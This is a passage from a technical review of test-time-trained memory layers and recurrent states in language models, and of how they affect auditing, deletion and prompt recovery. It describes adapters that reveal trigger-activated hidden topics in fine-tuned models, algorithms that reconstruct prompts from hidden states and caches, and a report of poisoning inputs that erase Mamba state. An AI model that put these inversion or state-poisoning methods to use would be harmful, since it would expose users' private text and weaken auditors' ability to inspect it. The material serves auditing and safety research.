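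Subtracting the initial weights doesn't always isolate what the memory stored from the text. Loo and colleagues' decay applies only to the change, but in Chen's formula $\alpha_t$ shrinks all the weights, including the initial ones. After 100 tokens at a constant $\alpha$ of 0.99, subtracting the full initial weights would leave −63% of them in the difference, regardless of the text. The inspector has to subtract the decayed initial weights instead, which requires the gates. LaCT also rescales its weights after every update, so its difference isn't a plain sum over tokens.

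### Does the memory store pairs?

*TNT* (Li, Behrouz and colleagues, 2025) describes these layers as memories in which a gradient step compresses the association between a key and its value into the network, and a query retrieves it. On this view, a better fit between keys and values should improve recall, and designers have added deeper networks and more elaborate optimisers to improve the fit.

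Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) reject this account in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*. They experimented on LaCT in a 760-million-parameter language model and in an image-synthesis model that draws a scene from a new viewpoint, and on ViTTT, a similar design for classifying images. When they took more gradient steps per update in the two trained LaCT models, the inner loss fell, but both models performed worse.

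They then retrained all three models with the gradient reversed, so that every update made the fit worse. In a separate test, they used each token's key in place of its query. Neither change hurt performance much.

| Version | Language model, perplexity (lower is better) | Image synthesis, signal-to-noise ratio (higher is better) | Image classification, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
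| Gradient reversed | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Key used as query | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

They also plotted the image-synthesis model's keys and queries in two dimensions and found them in largely separate regions. The network therefore receives queries unlike any key it was trained on, so they think it can't retrieve reliably.

Their alternative explanation starts from the last layer of the network. If that layer is linear and has no bias term, the output for a query is

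$$o_t = \Big(W_0 + \sum_{i \le t} g_i\, \phi_i(k_i)^\top\Big)\, \phi_{t+1}(q_t)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is everything below the last layer, with the weights it had when token $i$ arrived, and $g_i$ is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the output, multiplied by the step size. This has the form of linear attention, with $\phi_i(k_i)$ as the key, $g_i$ as the value and $\phi_{t+1}(q_t)$ as the query. Liu and colleagues conclude that the gradient step is a learned way of mixing keys, values and queries. On this view, extra steps hurt because they produce a different mixture from the one the model trained with.

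The derivation is exact for plain gradient steps, and momentum only rescales the values. It is not exact for LaCT, which orthogonalises each update, making the update's nonzero singular values roughly equal. Liu and colleagues move this operation inside the sum and apply it to each token's outer product separately, but the operation is not linear. For example, orthogonalising $A + A$ gives the same matrix as orthogonalising $A$, whereas orthogonalising each $A$ separately and adding the results gives twice that matrix.

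Their experiments are also weaker evidence against storage than against the importance of a good fit. Both LaCT and ViTTT use the dot-product loss. In a single-matrix memory, reversing the gradient of this loss stores $-v$ instead of $v$, but a retrained model can learn to compute values of the opposite sign, so the memory holds the same pairs as before. Reversal would be a harsher test for a squared-error memory, where a reversed full-strength write would double the old content under a key instead of erasing it.

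The dot-product loss also has no minimum. In a single matrix, each extra step adds the same write again, so the loss keeps falling while the output overshoots the value. LaCT's rescaling complicates this, but a lower loss doesn't necessarily bring the output closer to the value.

Li and colleagues had already noticed the mismatch between queries and keys. They treat it as a defect and address it by projecting each query towards the directions of the keys seen so far, using a running sum of $k k^\top$. They also found that a 550-million-parameter Titans model predicted text best when it updated at the same chunk size as in training, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' explanation of the extra steps.

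A layer described as linear attention still stores key–value pairs, with crosstalk between them. Liu and colleagues have undermined the assumption that the keys and values in the loss mean what their names suggest. An inspector who queries the memory with a token's key may get back something close to the stored value, while the model reads the memory with quite different vectors.

Removing the text gives a more direct measure of what such a memory retains. Cho and colleagues had a 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 model read up to 128,000 tokens into its memory networks, then answer a question without access to the text. The model found a single hidden item 96% of the time. Its memory uses the same dot-product loss as LaCT, so a layer of this type can hold retrievable facts.

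Tandon and colleagues ran a similar test on 3-billion-parameter models and got the opposite result. The table shows how often the models recovered a hidden passkey. Except in the full-attention model, the attention layers covered only the latest 8,000 tokens.

| Text length | Share of text inside the attention window | Window only | LaCT layers added | TTT-E2E | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
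| 8,000 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16,000 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 32,000 | 25% | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 64,000 | 12.5% | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 128,000 | 6.25% | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

The first three models found the passkey about as often as it would fall inside the window by chance, so their updated weights apparently contributed nothing to exact recall. TTT-E2E still predicted ordinary text better than full attention did at every length. Tandon and colleagues describe this as compression that leaves out details that seem irrelevant.

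Training probably explains much of the difference. Cho and colleagues trained the parameters around the memory to produce correct answers from it, while Tandon and colleagues trained on predicting web pages and books. Memories with the same inner loss can have near-perfect recall or none, so an inspector can't infer from the loss what a memory keeps. Kuratov and colleagues also trained their model to answer from memory. In their tests, extra gradient steps increased the number of key–value pairs the memory could hold, but their loss measures whether the model can reproduce the text.

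Liu and colleagues' ablations suggest that some memories are more complicated than they need to be. Updating only the last layer gave LaCT's language model a perplexity of 15.93, better than the original 16.43. It also keeps the features below that layer fixed, which removes one obstacle to interpreting the difference between the weights before and after. Also removing the rescaling, extra layers, learned step sizes, momentum and orthogonalisation reduced the memory to ordinary linear attention, with a perplexity of 16.80.

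Loo and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. A 340-million-parameter model that also updates its hidden layer scored 41.9% on extracting facts from web pages, compared with 32.5% for Gated DeltaNet. The researchers didn't match the sizes of the two memories, so the extra capacity may account for some of the gain.

### Comparing the memory before and after

The starting weights of a test-time-trained memory are always known, because they are part of the released model and every new session begins from them. Someone auditing a fine-tuned model, by contrast, may not have the original. If an operator carries a memory over from one session to the next, the starting weights are still available, but the difference between them and the current weights then combines the changes from all the sessions.

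The simplest way to compare the weights before and after is to measure the size and rank of the change in each layer. A low-rank change means that only a few directions moved. Any text changes the weights, so these measurements need a baseline from other texts of the same length. The method works poorly with orthogonalised updates, which discard most of the information about how strong each direction was.

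A more informative test is to send the same inputs through both versions of the memory and subtract the outputs:

$$f_{W_T}(k) - f_{W_0}(k)$$

This works for a network of any depth and doesn't require splitting the weights into pairs. The inspector needs relevant keys, which can come from a replay or from a passage suspected of being in the session. Queries and keys can lie in different regions, so repeating the test with the model's own queries is worthwhile. The running sum that Li and colleagues use for their projection would help here, since it shows which key directions the text has used.

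When the loss is defined on text, as in TTT-E2E and GradMem, an inspector can compare how well the model predicts a suspected passage from the starting memory and from the final one. A clear improvement suggests that the session contained the passage or something similar, and testing a matched passage from another source would help to tell which. An inspector can read GradMem's memory more directly by giving its vectors to the model as input and having it generate text, since the vectors are meant to let the model reproduce the document.

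These comparisons don't show that the model uses the information found in its memory. To test this, the inspector can restore the starting weights, in one layer or in all of them, and ask the same questions again. If the model still gives the same answer, that answer probably came from the attention window or the slow weights. The inspector also has to reset the momentum to its starting value, or the momentum will carry part of the old text into the next update.

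Restoring only part of the memory can also break the model for reasons unrelated to what the memory stored. Loo and colleagues switched off the hidden layer's updates while their main 340-million-parameter model read its prompt. Its perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 26.93 to over 300. A variant trained with a readout that starts at zero performed well with the same updates switched off. So the size of the performance drop depends on how the model was trained with its memory, as well as on what the memory contained.

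### Training a model to describe its own changes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, have a fine-tuned model describe in words how fine-tuning changed it. Their method, diff interpretation tuning, starts with thousands of fine-tuned copies of one model, each with a known label. They then train a single adapter, a small low-rank addition to the weights, so that any copy with the adapter attached gives the right label when asked about its own fine-tuning. They test the adapter on copies that were not used to train it.

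In the main experiment, each copy had a hidden topic, such as basketball, that it brought up only when the user's message began with a particular three-digit code. Each fine-tune made a rank-one change to every linear layer. The researchers made 4,760 copies, trained the adapter on 4,660 and tested it on the other 100 by asking "What topic were you trained on?" Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

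| Qwen3-4B | Copies with a hidden topic | Copies trained on news stories |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the copy directly, without an adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| Adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on news stories | 1.22 | 4.22 |

Asking the copy 20 ordinary questions without its code scored only 1.38. The adapter still scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of the code. It also worked on higher-rank fine-tunes. On fine-tunes that changed every weight freely, it still worked well in Gemma3-4B but did noticeably worse in Qwen3-4B.

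In the news experiment, each copy learned 100 invented stories that shared one headline, which the stories never stated. A separate adapter was trained on 8,760 such copies to produce the headline. As the table shows, neither adapter worked on the other's task. Goel and colleagues attribute this to narrow training data and expect more varied examples to help.

When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the code instead of the topic, it was right for 0 of 100 copies in each of five models. They suspect that working backwards from a behaviour to its trigger is harder than displaying the behaviour. Recovering an exact string from a memory, such as an account number, might be similarly hard, though a stored fact isn't a trigger and the experiment didn't test this. The researchers also leave open whether the adapter reads the changed weights or the activations those weights produce.

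Goel and colleagues tested diff interpretation tuning only on ordinary fine-tunes. The work on test-time-trained memory described above does not apply the method, though other researchers may have tried. Training examples would be easier to produce for this kind of memory. Goel and colleagues needed a separate fine-tuning run for each example, whereas a model with a test-time-trained memory changes its weights whenever it reads a document, and the document supplies the label.

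TTT-E2E would be the natural place to start, because its memory consists of ordinary feed-forward layers. Researchers could run the model over thousands of documents, train an adapter to name each document's subject and main facts, and test it on new documents. They would have to empty the attention window before asking, so that answers can't come from recent text, and check that the adapter fails when the starting weights are restored, to rule out good guesses. The weight changes would have far higher rank than the rank-one fine-tunes in Goel and colleagues' main test, so their weaker result on unrestricted fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B is the more relevant guide.

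## Does replacing the context cache with a compressed state destroy the audit trail?

Even if an adapter could name the subject of every document a memory had read, an auditor still wouldn't have the documents' text. A softmax-attention cache comes much closer to providing it because the cache has one entry per token, in order. An auditor can find the entry for a particular word, hide it from later queries, or cut the cache off just before it. The auditor's loss when a recurrent state replaces the cache depends on how much the auditor could learn from its entries and on what else the operator has kept.

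### Recovering a prompt from a transformer

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that a transformer's internal vectors identify its input. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. For two different prompts $s$ and $s'$, the researchers look at the squared distance between the vectors that the last layer produces at the last token:

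$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the slow weights. A standard transformer is built from real-analytic functions, and a real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution land in such a set with probability zero. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts, so $h$ isn't zero everywhere, and random initial weights almost surely separate the prompts too. They then show that a finite number of gradient-descent steps can't move the weights into the set where $h$ is zero. There were no collisions in billions of comparisons between prompts in six language models.

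The theorem assumes exact real numbers and a maximum prompt length. Nikolaou and colleagues note that quantisation, which rounds numbers to a limited set of levels, can cause collisions. The theorem also gives no minimum distance between two vectors.

The SIPIT algorithm recovers the prompt one token at a time. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the prompt is "a b". The vector at the first position depends only on the first token, so an attacker runs the model on each candidate and keeps the one that reproduces the vector. With "a" fixed, the attacker tries "a a", "a b" and "a c" at the second position. For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, this takes at most $T \times V$ trials, whereas guessing the whole prompt at once could take $V^T$.

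The saving depends on having the vector for every position at some layer. Nikolaou and colleagues say the last vector alone is enough in principle, but leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work. An attention cache has an entry for every position, while a recurrent layer keeps only its latest state.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) describes a slower method. At each position, it uses gradient descent to adjust an artificial input vector until GPT-2, a small transformer, produces the target vector, then looks for a nearby real token that does the same. The method recovered every token in 66.9% of 450 ten-token passages of web text, and in 97.5% of 200 passages when given twice as many steps and five times as many candidate tokens. A wrong token leaves a large mismatch that persists through the rest of the sequence, so an attacker can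 detect the error without knowing the original text. The released SIPIT code was faster and more accurate, recovering all 100 such passages at 0.65 seconds per token.

Both methods start from the vectors that pass between layers, but a serving system keeps keys and values, sometimes in compressed form. Kvedaras and Rasymas worked from the cache instead, fitting a linear map from one layer's cached vector to the token's input embedding and then picking the nearest embedding in the whole vocabulary. In Kimi-VL, a transformer that compresses its keys and values into a single vector, this method identified every token from the first layer, 97.5% from the second, and 93.4% from the third.

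Kvedaras and Rasymas identified tokens from cached layers with accuracy typically between 50% and 80%, though it could be as low as about 20% at the worst layer. This is weaker than their statement that every cached layer they tested identifies most tokens. The figures are lower bounds, because the decoder is deliberately simple and uses one layer at a time.

A hybrid model keeps less of this trail. Kimi-VL caches 31,104 bytes per token across 27 attention layers, while the hybrid Kimi Linear caches 8,064 bytes per token across seven. Kimi Linear's first layer is also recurrent, so it has no first-layer cache entry that depends only on the token. When Kvedaras and Rasymas translated its cache for another model, they had to supply the token identities separately.

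### What a fixed size rules out

A state of $B$ bits can take at most $2^B$ different values, while there are $V^n$ possible texts of $n$ tokens. Once

$$n \log_2 V > B$$

at least two texts must leave exactly the same state. With two letters and a two-bit state, for example, the eight possible three-letter texts have only four states to share. No state of fixed size and finite precision can therefore be injective over texts of unlimited length.

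Real models reach this limit only at very long lengths. By the earlier calculation, the recurrent state of Qwen3.5-2B has room for about 4.2 million tokens. Attempts to rebuild text from Mamba states showed losses long before the limit. Below it, two texts may still produce the same state, but the counting argument doesn't prove that any do. Above it, some texts must share a state, but we can't tell from the argument which ones, and most strings of tokens are gibberish that no user would type.

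The same argument applies to the single vector in the injectivity theorem. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers in its last vector, or 12,288 bits at 16 bits per number. Its longest input is 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, and specifying an input of that length takes about 16,000 bits. Some full-length inputs must therefore share a last vector at that precision. The full cache avoids this problem because it grows with every token.

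In exact arithmetic, a recurrent model might well be injective too. Its gates and updates are also smooth functions of the weights, so a similar proof seems possible, but Nikolaou and colleagues cover only transformers. Such a proof would not help an auditor much if two states differed by less than the rounding error.

### Deleting one record

Deletion is a hard test of an audit trail because the operator has to show that something is absent. Ramesh (2026), in *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention*, compares each attempted deletion with the "never-stored state", which the same model would have built from the same conversation without the record. In his example, a physician mentions a provisional diagnosis of pneumonia, continues discussing the case, then asks the assistant to forget the diagnosis after tests rule it out.

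An operator might try to subtract the record's contribution from the state. To measure that contribution, the operator compares two runs, one with the record and one without, and saves the difference between their states immediately after the record. Ramesh calls this difference a receipt. Later tokens change the record's contribution, so the operator has to apply the same updates to the receipt before subtracting it.

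Let $S_t^+$ be the state with the record and $S_t^-$ the state without it. In a delta-rule layer with decay, both follow $S_t = A_t S_{t-1} + b_t$, where $A_t$ fades and erases old content and $b_t$ is the new write. (Ramesh's matrices are the transpose of these.) The difference $\Delta_t = S_t^+ - S_t^-$ then obeys

$$\Delta_t = A_t^+ \Delta_{t-1} + F_t, \qquad F_t = (A_t^+ - A_t^-)\,S_{t-1}^- + (b_t^+ - b_t^-)$$

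The first term carries the record's original effect forward. The second, which Ramesh calls forcing, is a new difference caused by the record's changes to the keys, values and gates of later tokens. Carrying the receipt forward and subtracting it gives the never-stored state if and only if the forcing terms, each carried to the end of the text, add up to zero.

Suppose the state is one number, 2 with the record and 1 without it, so the receipt is 1. At the next token, both runs keep the old state in full, but the run with the record adds 1 and the other adds 0. The final states are 3 and 1. Subtracting the receipt from 3 gives 2, which is 1 more than the target because of the extra write.

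The records needed to keep a receipt up to date also depend on the update rule. If a layer only adds to its state, the receipt stays the same. Under Mamba-2's decay, it shrinks by a known factor. The delta rule mixes the key channels, so the operator needs every later key and gate, in order, to update the receipt. For example, the receipt $(1, 0)$ becomes $(3/8, -1/8)$ after one step with decay 1/2, write strength 1/2 and a unit-length key pointing equally along both channels.

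Ramesh tested this on the 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear. When he reused the later keys, values and gates from the run with the record, the calculation matched the record's effect to within about six parts in a million. But it did little to recover the reference state, which came from a run that never stored the record. Immediately after the record, the states from the two runs differed by a median of 30.8% of the reference state's size, and after 4,096 more tokens they still differed by 4.5%. Subtracting the carried receipt reduced this to 4.4%, while subtracting the original, uncarried receipt raised it to 27.5%. By then, most of the remaining difference came from how the record had changed the processing of later text.

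His main experiment compared several methods on 40 invented administrative contexts, such as shipping and laboratory entries. Each contained one record to delete, with a unique code, and three records to keep. He tested deletion after another 128 or 1,024 tokens. He asked the model for the code directly, and he also simulated an attacker who already suspects a particular code. The attacker gives the model three prompts and averages the probability scores the model assigns to that code.

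The table shows how often the model returned the deleted code and how well the attacker's score separated these contexts from contexts that never held the record. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Ramesh set the attacker's threshold on 40 separate contexts, aiming for 5% false alarms, and the actual rate was 7.5%.

| Method | Exact answers, out of 40 | AUC of the scoring test | Contexts flagged |
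|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 40 | 1.000 | 100% |
| Instruction to forget | 33 | 1.000 | 100% |
| Receipt carried forward and subtracted | 40 | 1.000 | 100% |
| Record's attention entries masked | 0 | 0.740 | 30% |
| Masking and subtraction together | 0 | 0.519 | 7.5% |
| Replay from a snapshot | 0 | 0.500 | 7.5% |

Masking removed every exact answer, but the attacker still flagged 12 of the 40 contexts (30%, with a 95% interval of 5% to 50%). The AUC of 0.740 has a much narrower interval, 0.695 to 0.809. The attacker needs the right candidate code and access to probability scores, so this result doesn't show that someone could extract an unknown code by chatting with the model.

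Subtraction alone didn't stop the model from giving the code, because the attention cache still held it. This agrees with Afendulev and colleagues' finding that hybrids recall exact items from the cache. Subtraction combined with masking brought the AUC close to chance, even though the corrected recurrent matrices still differed from the reference by about 70% of the original difference on average. States can therefore differ greatly even when a test with three fixed queries performs near chance at detecting the record. Ramesh did not try attacks that adapt their questions to earlier answers.

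Replay restores a snapshot from before the record, skips the record, and processes the remaining text again. In all 80 contexts, including the 40 used to set the threshold, the result exactly matched an independent run without the record. The comparison covered 80 recurrent and convolution arrays, 14 attention arrays, the position counters and the full list of next-token scores. The match was expected, because both runs process the same tokens in the same chunks with the same software. It confirms that the snapshot left nothing out and that the software gives repeatable results.

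Replay can also correct a record. In twelve further contexts, Ramesh replaced a record with a new version and replayed the rest. The model then gave the new answer and never the old one.

But replay keeps all the later messages unchanged, including any that repeat the deleted record. In the physician's case, the assistant might have written a summary influenced by the wrong diagnosis, and that summary would stay in the text unless someone removed it too. Regenerating the assistant's replies would avoid this but produce a conversation that the user never had.

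### What snapshots make possible

Serving systems already save copies of recurrent states, though for speed. Many requests begin with the same text, such as an earlier part of a conversation, and a server can avoid reprocessing that text if it has saved the model's memory of it. The server can cut an attention cache at almost any position. But a recurrent layer overwrites its state at every token, so the server can resume only from positions where it saved a copy (Wang and Wang, 2026, *FrontierReplay*). By default, vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, saves copies at multiples of 528 tokens for Qwen3.5-9B and 1,568 for Falcon-H1-7B.

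An auditor who has two consecutive snapshots and the text between them can replay the text from the first snapshot and compare the result with the second. A match is strong evidence that the log is complete and that nobody has edited the state. The auditor can also compute the state at any token in between, trace an output through the layers, or remove a passage and rerun the rest.

Without the text, snapshots show much less. Probing them can narrow down when a fact entered the state, for example between tokens 1,056 and 1,584. An auditor could also test a suspected passage by running it from the first snapshot, but the result will match the next snapshot exactly only if every token in the gap is right. With a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, there are $262{,}144^{528}$ possible 528-token passages, far too many to try, whereas a per-position cache can be searched one token at a time, in at most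 about 138 million trials. The latest snapshot may also hold less than an earlier one, because *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) reports that some inputs can make Mamba models lose earlier content.

Replaying a short stretch of text takes little time. Wang and Wang measured about 54 microseconds per token for Qwen3.5-9B to read a prompt on one data-centre chip. At that rate, a gap of 528 tokens takes about 28 milliseconds, and 100,000 tokens take a little over five seconds. Ramesh timed replay of a 128-record conversation on a desktop computer. Deleting the oldest record required 6.70 seconds of reprocessing, almost as long as the 6.77 seconds for a full rebuild, and deleting the newest required none. Saving a snapshot after every record used 5.22 gibibytes. Keeping only every sixteenth snapshot used 0.36 gibibytes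 and raised the average replay time from 3.49 to an estimated 3.89 seconds.

Wang and Wang's own system uses a faster kind of replay. While the model reads a prompt, the system logs the inputs to the recurrent updates, then recomputes only those updates up to the position to be saved. This was 6 to 37 times faster per token than running the whole model, and the resulting states were bit-for-bit identical. But the log takes 363 kibibytes per token in Qwen3.5-9B, so after about 139 tokens it is larger than a 49.1-mebibyte snapshot.

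An auditor can use this shortcut to see what state the model had, but not to delete a record. The logged keys, values and gates come from a run that included the record, so skipping the record's own writes would leave its influence on everything after it. Ramesh's test with reused inputs has the same limitation.

The snapshots that serving systems make are also a poor archive. In Wang and Wang's setup, a 32-gibibyte cache had room for only 105 to 208 snapshots, and the server discards old ones to make space. Kvedaras and Rasymas found that rounding Kimi Linear's recurrent states from 32 to 16 bits measurably shifted its next-token predictions, so an archive meant for exact replay needs to store them at the precision the model ran with.

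Some serving methods rebuild an approximate state from the last few hundred tokens instead of restoring a saved one. Wang and Wang found that one such method lowered accuracy by 13% to 17% on texts of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens. An exact replay of a session served this way would produce a state that the model never had while answering.

Text can be an incomplete record for a transformer too. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a model that processes each generated token together with an internal vector from the previous token, so an ordinary pass over the stored text doesn't rebuild its cache. In a test on four answers averaging 420 tokens, three passes came close, with errors of about 1.2% in the keys and values and the same top prediction at 99.88% of positions.

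### Two views of the trail

Some of these researchers describe compression as a loss of provenance. Ramesh writes that a statement in a recurrent state no longer has a token entry that someone can simply remove, and Kvedaras and Rasymas write that such a state cannot be expanded back to tokens. The loss would matter most to an investigator who has a running system's memory but no logs. They could recover much of the prompt from an attention cache, and the attention weights would show which positions a layer was attending to, but a recurrent state would give them only what probes, lenses or trained decoders can find.

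Above the first layer, however, each cache entry also contains information from earlier tokens, so deleting the entry for a password leaves any information about it in later entries. The injectivity result implies that the vector at the last token almost surely differs depending on whether the password was in the prompt. Removing a record exactly from a transformer's cache therefore also requires recomputing every later entry.

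The opposing view is that the logged transcript is the real record, for recurrent models as for transformers. Ramesh's replay results are the best evidence for this view. The transcript is also small enough to store easily. At three bytes per token, a million tokens of text take about 3 megabytes, while one snapshot of Qwen3.5-9B's state takes about 51. To replay the transcript, the operator also has to keep the model version, the starting state, and the way the software divided the text into chunks. No published work appears to argue either view at length as a claim about auditing. The two views are compatible, since one is about the state alone and the other is about the state together with its log.

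Replacing the context cache with a compressed state damages the audit trail if the text is also deleted. A company might delete transcripts after 30 days to protect its users, while an assistant carries its recurrent state from one session to the next. Fu and colleagues showed that probes can still find private facts in a state many turns later. Without the transcripts, nobody could replay the sessions to remove those facts or check that they were gone.

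Replay also takes longer when memory persists across sessions. Removing a sentence from the first of fifty sessions requires reprocessing every later one, and the result can't be exact if any session is missing. With a snapshot from the start of the current session, an auditor can replay that session but can't remove anything older. Snapshots taken after the deleted sentence also contain its effects, so the operator has to discard or rebuild them.
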